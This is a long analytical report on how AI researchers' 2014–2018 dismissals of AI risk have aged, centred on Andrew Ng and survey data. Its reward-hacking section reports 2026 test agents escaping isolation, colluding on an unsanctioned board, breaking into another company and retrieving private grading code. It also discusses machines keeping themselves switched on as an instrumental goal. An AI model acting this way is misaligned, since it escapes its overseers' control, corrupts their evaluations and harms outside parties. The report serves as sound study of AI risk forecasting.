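# How AI researchers' dismissals of advanced AI risk from 2014 to 2018 have aged

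## The public argument over AI risk in 2014–2018 and how to score it

Since the early years of artificial intelligence (AI), some people have worried that machines might one day outthink humans and escape their control. For decades, the people who worried about this were mostly philosophers and novelists. Between 2014 and 2018 the worry reached the newspapers, and journalists asked AI researchers to respond. Many said there was little to fear. They argued that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that machines would have no motive to harm anybody, or that it was too early to work on the problem. This report calls such a statement, made in public by a working AI researcher, a *dismissal*. AI has changed enough since then that many of these dismissals can now be checked.

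### Why reporters were asking

Much of the attention to AI risk traces to *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). The title refers to machines much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom worried mainly about an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, and about whether people could set the starting conditions so that they would survive one.

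Famous people took up the theme within months. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported the remark, and The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) traced it to Bostrom's work. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview, which appears in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that he feared a full AI would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, addressed the subject in a Reddit question session on 28 January 2015. His answer, printed in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015), was milder than the headlines.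 He said that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that the danger would come a few decades later.

Researchers had meanwhile issued a statement of their own, which was more sympathetic to people worried about AI than the later disputes suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter that called for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January 2015 and counts over 70 scientists among the first to sign. Thousands more signed later. The signatories include Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI.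 Both spent the next few years arguing against fear of superintelligence, which did not contradict the letter, since it gives no date for human-level AI and does not mention extinction. Musk then gave $10 million for safety research, as Galef announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

### What machine learning could do at the time

Machine learning, the method behind nearly all the progress of those years, has a program adjust itself to examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best results were in perception. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and called this better than human level. An error means the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The same team's error rate in the previous year's contest was 8.06%.

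Speech recognition was close behind, though researchers disagreed about how close. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported that a Microsoft system got 5.8% of words wrong on recorded telephone conversations, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. A team at IBM responded within months with *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), which found that expert transcribers aiming for high quality made fewer mistakes than Microsoft had measured, so the machines were still behind.

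Game-playing programs made the headlines. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) described a program from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, that learned 49 Atari video games from only the screen image, the available moves and the score. The program beat earlier learning programs on 43 of the games and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) described the win as coming "a decade earlier than many predicted".

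Programs still struggled with language, however. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported roughly 60% fewer errors than the company's previous translator and results near those of average bilingual humans on some test sets, but no program could yet hold a conversation. In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Vinyals and Le trained a Google chatbot on film subtitles. It answered correctly that cats cannot fly, but also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. It described itself as a lawyer, then as a doctor when the question was reworded.

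The Winograd Schema Challenge tested for the same weakness. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. According to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best of four entrants at the only contest, in July 2016, scored 58% on a preliminary round of similar pronoun puzzles, and nobody won a prize. In early 2017, Gates complained that computers still could not read a textbook and pass a test, in remarks quoted by the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017). Anyone who had seen that chatbot fail at subtraction had decent grounds for doubting that its successors would soon do research mathematics.

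### Four claims inside a dismissal

Most dismissals of AI risk combine at least two of the following claims, and each claim needs its own evidence. In the last row, *safety work* means research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control.

| Claim | Subject | Invented example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When a given AI capability will arrive | "No program will pass a medical exam before 2040." | A program passes one earlier |
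| Method | Whether present techniques can lead to human-level AI | "Neural networks will never get there, however large." | Neural networks get there |
| Motive | Whether machines will have goals that conflict with ours | "A machine will not resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to." | A machine resists although nobody intended it |
| Priority | Whether safety work is useful or urgent at a given time | "A student who takes up AI safety this year is wasting the year." | Early work turns out to have been needed |

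*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists all four among some three dozen objections. Yampolskiy wants fewer sceptics and compares them to people who deny climate change, so his catalogue is more useful for identifying the objections than for judging them.

People combined these claims in surprising ways. Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full AI would come within the next few decades and that humans would stay in charge for "a decently long time". Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety organisation, held nearly the reverse view. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, written in the same season, he reported that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI *later* than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted safety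 work to begin at once, because they thought it would probably take several decades. To use invented numbers, if the safety problem takes thirty years to solve and human-level AI is forty years away, there are ten years to spare; if AI is twenty years away, the work is already ten years late. A researcher who correctly says "forty years" can therefore still be wrong to add "so leave it to our grandchildren", because ten years is a small margin for a guess of this kind.

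A sceptic can also be right about the method and wrong about the timeline. For example, a sceptic might have said in 2016 that neural networks alone would never reach human level and that human-level AI was a century away. If someone adds a missing ingredient in 2030 and human-level AI follows in 2035, the claim about neural networks will have been correct, but the predicted date will have been about eighty years too late.

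Claims about an AI's motives need the closest reading, because the two sides were often discussing different things. The concern in Muehlhauser's article was that a capable system with a task to finish will tend to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with the task. Staying switched on is then an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it serves some other goal. The article denied that the concern was a machine that would "wake up" and turn malicious. The computer scientist Michael Littman was one of four researchers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a blog post that answered Musk, Hawking and Gates by pointing out that none of them worked in AI. Littman took near-term accidents seriously, such as trading programs crashing the economy, but rejected predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". He may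 well be right about that, but the argument from instrumental goals doesn't depend on a machine waking up or turning malicious.

### How to score an old statement

Whether a statement can be scored depends most on whether it gives a date, as "not before 2025" does and "a long way off" does not. Five days after the open letter appeared, one of its signatories, the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh (2015), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that AI able to threaten society was likely to take another 30 or 40 years, and admitted that researchers had been saying so for the last 30 or 40 years. Taken literally, his forecast is for 2045 to 2055, so nobody can mark it right or wrong in 2026, though we can ask whether it looks more or less likely than it did. For statements with no date, the best approach is to look for something concrete that the speaker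 described as missing, such as Gates's textbook, and check whether it now exists.

Wording matters almost as much, because a forecast may fail under one definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and remain open under another. In the survey of leading AI scientists that Muehlhauser cited, the term meant a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. In a larger 2016 survey, it meant unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

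A program can also pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to detect. Programs solved the Winograd puzzles in 2019, so a person who had said in 2016 that no program would do so within five years was wrong. But the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that clever techniques would beat the puzzles without any understanding, and Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that he was correct. Several of these researchers had helped to create or run the challenge, which gives their concession some weight.

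Forecasts that state a probability can be scored numerically. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls events 90% likely, about nine in ten of them happen. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

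Suppose a researcher says in 2016, with 95% confidence, that something will not happen within ten years. This gives the event a probability of 0.05. If it happens, the researcher's score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. If it does not happen, the score is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Compared with that, the confident researcher scores about 0.25 better if right and about 0.65 worse if wrong, so the confident forecast does better on average only if the true chance of the event is below 27.5%.

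The rule also rewards honesty. If an event has true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

However, one miss proves little. Twenty forecasts at 95% confidence with one failure have an average score of 0.0475, which is what a perfectly calibrated person should expect. Most researchers of 2014–2018 left only one or two remarks and no percentages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It adds that two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently because they weigh harms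 and benefits differently. Every claim about priorities depends partly on that kind of judgement, which later events cannot settle.

### AI from 2018 to December 2026

In 2018 the newest language programs did no better on Winograd sentences than a program that always picks the most common answer. Kocijan and colleagues record that the best score had reached 90.1% by November 2019. The gain came from networks that had first trained on huge amounts of ordinary text. The same method at larger scale led to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, credit ChatGPT and DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold with bringing the subject into popular thought. From 2024 OpenAI's o-series models worked through problems at length before answering. Agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves,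 came next. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, writes that in November 2025 two new models made coding agents reliable enough for daily use.

Progress was faster still in 2026, eleven years after the chatbot that could not subtract two from ten. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review by an investor in AI companies, describes tests that were meant to last for years but on which scores neared the maximum within months. It also cites an internal index at the AI company Anthropic, on which its model Claude led 26% of measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*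 (2026) notes that a machine has verified the proof. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to identify who made an anonymous sketchbook of 1808, according to a history professor's account in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. People still set the research agenda, as VentureBeat observes. Benaich calls AI's abilities "spiky" and finds no demonstration yet of AI that keeps improving itself without human help. Robots lag well behind. One company's leading model scored 66% on unfamiliar physical tasks, by the company's own measure.

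AI has not caused a catastrophe, although AI agents did break into outside companies' computers during tests in 2026. This is weak evidence about long-run risk. Bostrom and Gates were worried about machines well beyond today's, and Gates thought the danger was decades away. Suppose that in 2014 one person gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026 and another gave no chance. The first person would have thought twelve years without a catastrophe 98% likely, and the second would have thought them certain, so those years shift the odds toward the second person's view by a factor of about 1.02.

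### Which statements to score

The best-known dismissals of AI risk from 2014–2018 are well known partly because they aged badly. People repeat failed predictions more often than successful ones, which distorts any collection of predictions. Suppose 200 researchers each made one forecast, and 180 held up while 20 failed. If later writers repeat half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and nine successes. They will conclude that experts are wrong more often than not, even though only 10% of the forecasts failed.

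Forecasters' lists of their own predictions, by contrast, tend to favour the successes. As evidence of good judgement, Allyn-Feuer cites a January 2020 warning about the new coronavirus and a 2016 statement that self-driving cars would not be on the market by 2021, but concedes that other predictions turned out less well. Sanders instead cites placings in forecasting tournaments, which are harder to cherry-pick because the organisers chose the questions.

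A statement therefore qualifies for scoring only if a named researcher made it publicly on a known date and the original source survives, so that readers can check the context. These conditions exclude hearsay and misquotation, but they still favour famous remarks, because the statements that are easy to find in the original were mostly made by prominent people during disputes. Surveys partly correct this bias, because their organisers chose whom to ask before anyone knew how the answers would age.

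## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and whether safety work was premature

Andrew Ng made one of the best-known dismissals when he compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Ng taught AI at Stanford, helped start the research group Google Brain, and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in February 2015, when the website Fusion asked him about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. In the interview, which is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he and others were building to software that would "turn evil". He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know. He did not work on preventing it for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists might one day suffer there from crowding and pollution, he said, but nobody could do anything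 productive about that yet.

Ng kept using the Mars comparison. He opened a Quora answer with it during his Baidu years, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, and added that nobody had even landed on Mars. He used it again on 9 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng told a San Francisco conference he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one. A year later he said at Stanford's business school that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years (Lynch, 2017). Yann LeCun held similar views.

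Ng did worry about jobs. He told Fusion that machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he expected AI to start replacing jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or, if the United States was not ready for that, paying people to study. By 2017 he was accusing others of using hype about evil AI to whitewash the job losses. In the Quora answer he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". He was therefore arguing that the same attention would do more good elsewhere.

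### What the comparison assumes

Ng's comparison works only if the danger is far off and nothing people do now would help. A distant danger may still call for an early start, as Muehlhauser argued, if the solution needs decades of research. And if the danger is close, not knowing how to work on it is little reassurance.

Both assumptions look obvious for Mars, but the second carries over badly to AI. Nobody can study crowding on Mars on a small scale because nobody lives there, but researchers could already study misbehaving software that way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a review of open research problems by a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, noted that learning programs were exploiting bugs in their environments, such as glitches that let them win video games. Colonists would also see crowding coming because they could count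 their population, whereas the paper warned that faults in a program's objective often go undetected inside a larger system.

Ng also made the danger easy to reject by describing it as software becoming sentient or turning evil. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the problem differently, in a statement shown to machine learning researchers for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He warned that the objective people give a machine may not match their values, which are very hard to pin down. He also argued that a capable machine would pursue instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, to achieve its objective.

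Russell supported the point about objectives with an argument about optimisation. When an outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, the machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if that improves the objective even slightly. For example, a delivery scheduler that optimises only for speed will choose the fastest schedule regardless of fuel use or risk to drivers. This requires no malice, so Ng's doubt that software would turn evil does not address Russell's problem.

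### Translation and the missing algorithms

The Fusion interviewer asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in forty years. Ng gave no date, but replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He cited English-to-Chinese translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all the world's text that exists in both languages, far more than any person could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

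He was right about the amount of text, and the gap has since grown. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 146 million words in twenty years, and a modern language model trains on thousands of times as many. Such a program might still reach human level, because an inefficient learner can make up the difference with more data if more is available.

There was not much more parallel text available, so the argument was strong in 2015. Ng pointed to a way around the shortage in the Quora answer. He wrote that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which is limited by the supply of labelled examples. Unsupervised learning needs no labels, so it can use far more data. Ng wrote that everybody hoped for a breakthrough in unsupervised learning, but nobody could predict when one would come.

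It came within a few years. Less than two years after the interview, Google's 2016 translator, which still learned from paired sentences, neared the level of bilingual people on some test sets. Researchers then trained networks on huge amounts of ordinary text. Networks trained this way beat the Winograd puzzles by 2019, and researchers kept making them larger. Translating between English and Chinese is now one of many things language models can do.

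Ng's claim about methods therefore holds up fairly well. Supervised learning on paired text did not lead to today's systems, and researchers needed new ideas. People can disagree about how different those ideas were, because they extended neural networks rather than replacing them. His timeline has aged much worse. Nothing about translation implied centuries, since a missing idea can take three years to find or three hundred. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 survey expected translation at the level of a fluent amateur within about eight years. "Hundreds of years, maybe thousands" cannot be called simply wrong, because Ng said that he did not know and machines still cannot do everything people can. But it looks like a poor guess now that one leading company credits its AI with about a quarter of its measured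 model research and development.

### Learning from human preferences

Ng's claim that nobody could work on the problem productively is easier to test, because some people were trying. Three months after his Stanford talk, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a program what people want, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the formula for that reward. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a rough formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. The researchers began with this difficulty and connected it to the concerns of Bostrom and Russell.

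Their solution was to let the program learn the reward from people's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The program acts in a simulated world, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which starts out knowing nothing about the task.
2. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
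3. The reward model adjusts itself so that its scores agree better with the choices people have made so far.

The third step uses a formula similar to the one used to rate chess players. Let *a* and *b* be the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. The model's probability that a person will prefer A is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)), where exp is the exponential function. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the probability is about 0.73. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, it is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over all the comparisons.

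To make this work in practice, the researchers trained a few reward models together and mostly asked people about pairs on which the models disagreed, although choosing pairs this way worsened results in some tasks. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even careful people make mistakes.

The method needed little human effort. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the program to do nearly as well as one that had access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some and fell short on others, and it never beat the first level of Q\*bert. The method also worked on a task for which nobody had a formula for the reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

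In one 2017 experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and none later, and the reward model captured only part of what they wanted. A program playing Pong, a table-tennis video game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the program learns. Researchers could therefore already learn practical lessons from a simple game about programs that pursue the wrong objective.

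Within a few years researchers were applying the method to language models. A model trained only on ordinary text learns to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI adapted its model GPT-3. People compared the model's written answers instead of video clips, and their preferences supplied the reward. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3, but human judges found that they answered more appropriately and followed explicit instructions more reliably. The paper cites Christiano and colleagues and a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues for the technique. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

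Safety research from the years of the Mars comparison became part of the most famous AI product of the following decade. This is strong evidence against the claim that early work had to be useless, but weaker evidence that the work made advanced AI safe. A system trained to win people's approval is only as good as their judgement. People can judge a backflip at a glance, and most can judge a short answer to a question, but nobody can reliably compare two long proofs or two large programs by looking them over. Amodei and colleagues had called this the problem of scalable oversight, in which the full check takes too much time and effort to run often, so the system learns from a quicker, less thorough one.

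### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued for early safety work in terms a sceptic could accept. Amodei and colleagues agreed with critics that talk of superintelligent machines could become speculative and imprecise, but argued that researchers did not need such scenarios. They listed five problems ready for experiments: harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, dangerous exploration, and bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions.

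In reward hacking, a program finds an easy way to score highly that defeats the purpose of the score. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. A designer might notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach and decide to reward bleach use, but the robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

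In the same review, Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to several general causes. A robot sees its surroundings imperfectly, so a reward based on what it sees is imperfect too. Complicated systems have more bugs to exploit. Some computer or sensor has to work out the reward, and a program that can act broadly enough may tamper with it. They predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They admitted that it might not occur in the simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could fix it without much harm.

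Ten years later, the problem clearly occurs in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account that on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called such escapes "scary" at a conference in August.

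The 2016 review warned that agents might tamper with whatever computes their reward, and suggested using a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to keep them away from it. The agents of 2026 did something close to what it described when they got out of their sandbox and looked for information about the scoring. A few incidents cannot show how the rate of reward hacking has changed since 2016, and these came from tests of hacking ability, which give an agent strong reason to probe for weaknesses. Still, when the best examples were bugs in video games, the review correctly identified a problem that engineers would face with much more capable systems.

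### The case against the early work

Much of the early work had no clear practical result. *Concrete Problems* proposed penalising a program for changing its environment, so that a robot carrying a box would not knock over a vase. Amodei and colleagues explained that the simplest version fails because the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. They also discussed penalising a program for having influence, using a standard mathematical measure of control, but on that measure a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, a very small amount. No such penalty has become a standard part of training language models. Ng could fairly say that people who designed safeguards for future robots in 2016 were guessing about machines that nobody had built.

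Others doubted the list itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the five problems, finds a real case that fits the definition of each, and examines what went wrong, focusing on aspects that existing safety frameworks do not adequately address. The 2016 review had sorted accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong, so it would be easy to miss a failure that began elsewhere, such as with the people who decided where to use a system.

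However, a low success rate is normal in research, and one widely used method can justify many abandoned ones. The more serious doubt is whether preference learning needed the safety researchers at all. Christiano and colleagues listed more than a dozen earlier studies of learning from human ratings or preferences, and described their own contribution as scaling the idea up to modern networks. They also cited a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on working out a reward from examples of good behaviour. Ng had helped to develop this related technique fifteen years before he said that he did not know how to work productively on preventing evil AI. Somebody would probably have applied preference learning to chatbots eventually for commercial reasons alone, so the safety researchers can claim only to have made it practical sooner.

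But "sooner" may not have been an advantage. Some people object that preference training sped up AI in general, because it turned an awkward text predictor into a product that anybody could use. The original paper gives this objection some support, since it presented the method as a way to "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with neural networks). In the invented example from earlier, human-level AI is forty years away and the safety problem needs thirty years of work, which leaves a margin of ten. If a discovery shortens the safety work by five years but brings human-level AI eight years closer, the margin falls to seven. Nobody has measured either effect for preference learning, so the net result could be positive or negative.

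This objection counts against the safety researchers, but it does not support Ng, whose Mars comparison implied that safety work was too early to have much effect. If preference training did hasten powerful AI, research on controlling AI mattered a great deal in 2017, and the researchers should have thought harder about how others would use their work.

### What other researchers thought in 2016

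Many researchers shared Ng's view, at least in a milder form. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a sample of machine learning researchers whether Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem "today", and how hard the problem was. They also asked how much society should prioritise safety research in general. The table condenses the answers, which were on five-point scales.

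| Question | Lower two answers | Middle answer | Upper two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | No: 30% | Moderately important: 31% | Important, or among the most important: 39% |
| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in AI? | Less: 63% | As valuable: 28% | More: 8% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Easier: 26% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 33% |
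| How much should society prioritise safety research, compared with now? | Less: 11% | The same: 41% | More: 47% |

Seven in ten respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, while 19% thought it was unimportant and 11% thought it wasn't a real problem. But nearly two-thirds thought that working on it in 2016 was less valuable than working on other problems, including 22% who thought it was much less valuable. The typical respondent seems to have thought that the problem was real but could wait, which is a milder version of Ng's position without his timescale of centuries.

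The last row doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because the survey defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier for people to interpret, checking software with formal proofs, and policy work. A researcher could want more of all that and still doubt the value of work on Russell's problem. The question also compared the ideal amount of effort with the existing amount, which was small, so "more" might have meant a few dozen extra people. AI Impacts wrote in its summary that it found "broad support" among researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That is fair for the premises, but generous for the conclusion that people should work on the problem now.

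Seventy-four respondents also described what they thought was the worriers' most important misunderstanding. Of these, 13 said that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, 11 said that people wrongly imagined AI in control of humans or in conflict with them, and six mentioned the expectation that AI would be human-like or sentient.

The survey closed on 28 June 2016, the same month *Concrete Problems* came out and a year before the paper on preferences. Most respondents were judging a field that had produced few experiments, so low expectations were reasonable. They were still too low, since within a year the field produced a method that went on to shape how companies train chatbots.

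### Ng's later position

ChatGPT did not change Ng's mind about extinction risk. Reporters now quote a figure from the written statement he submitted to a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, writes that Ng put the odds of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in ten million over a century. But in the original, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng offered the number as a hypothetical example of how to make such an estimate, admitted that his assumptions were debatable, and applied it only to a scenario in which an AI system "takes over", though he added that he believed the risk of this scenario to be vanishingly small.

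The estimate multiplies three probabilities. Ng gave less than 1 in 1,000 to a leading AI system going rogue and picking a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He gave less than 1 in 100 to other leading AI systems failing to notice and either raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 to the rogue system gaining the means to kill everybody. The product is less than 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and that assumption should raise the later probabilities. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so a fault in one makes the same fault in another more likely. A rogue system that nobody has noticed also has more time to gather the means it needs. If both of the later probabilities are 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher than Ng's. If the first is also 1 in 10,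 the result is 1 in 1,000. None of these numbers, including Ng's, rests on much evidence. The respondents of 2016 gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from machines that outdo people at every task. That is 500,000 times Ng's figure, although it assumes that such machines exist, has no time limit, and covers more than extinction.

The events of 2026 bear on his first two steps. Ng supported the first by arguing that AI systems already knew that people wanted them to obey laws and avoid harm. The OpenAI agents still broke into another company's computers, though nothing suggests that any of them wanted to harm humanity. For the second step, he relied partly on other AI systems to raise the alarm, but in July more than half of the agents joined the attack. The agents were all in one company's test, so rival systems might behave better, but his figure of 1 in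 100 now looks optimistic.

Ng's view of the value of studying such risks had changed. In 2016 he did not want to be on the committee, but in 2023 he asked the Senate to fund government agencies to lay out concrete scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the odds of each. He expected this to show which worries were realistic, and evidently thought that many were not. Still, he was describing productive work on the subject, which his Mars comparison had ruled out.

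He also changed his emphasis on jobs. In *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* (2026), a letter in the newsletter The Batch on 8 May, Ng called stories of mass unemployment irresponsible. He pointed to strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3%, and blamed AI companies for exaggerating what their products could replace. Other data so far support him. Buntz cites a Gallup survey from early 2026 in which 1% of people out of work after a layoff named AI or automation as the reason. Ng had never predicted a particular unemployment rate, so the letter does not refute what he said in 2016. But by his own account, the problem he once ranked above AI safety has turned out smaller than people feared.

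Ng also talks about shorter timescales now. On the same conference stage as Hinton in August 2026, he disputed the idea that AI was becoming a separate species that could take over the world. He said people would keep an advantage because they have accumulated far more context about their lives and work, and he saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". This forecast is not strictly comparable to his earlier one, because it concerns a narrower matter than evil AI. But decades are much shorter than the centuries he used to mention, and someone starting a career now could live long enough to see the new forecast proved wrong.

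On 17 September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". According to Constantin, Ng accused the AI industry of stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation, as he believed it had done earlier in the boom. The latest wave had begun nine days before, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Constantin's outlet investigated the posts that followed and found that they were imitative rather than coordinated. AI companies do have an interest in rules that burden their competitors, as Ng had told the Senate, but that cannot explain why some of the same people were worried before they had companies to protect. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while working at Google Brain, which Ng had helped start.

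## Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of senior AI researchers

Ng gave only his own opinion, but Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI tried to show with survey data that most leading researchers saw no threat either. He had joined the argument in December 2014 with an essay against Musk and Hawking. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his main point, that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting AI to act for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations, and pointed out that AI programs at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test. In 2016 he polled his colleagues in response to an earlier survey that Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*.

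### The survey by Müller and Bostrom

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, which here meant a machine able to do most human professions at a typical person's level. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report replies from four groups:

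- 43 of 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (49%)
- 72 of 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a branch of research that aims directly at general ability (65%)
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association (10%)
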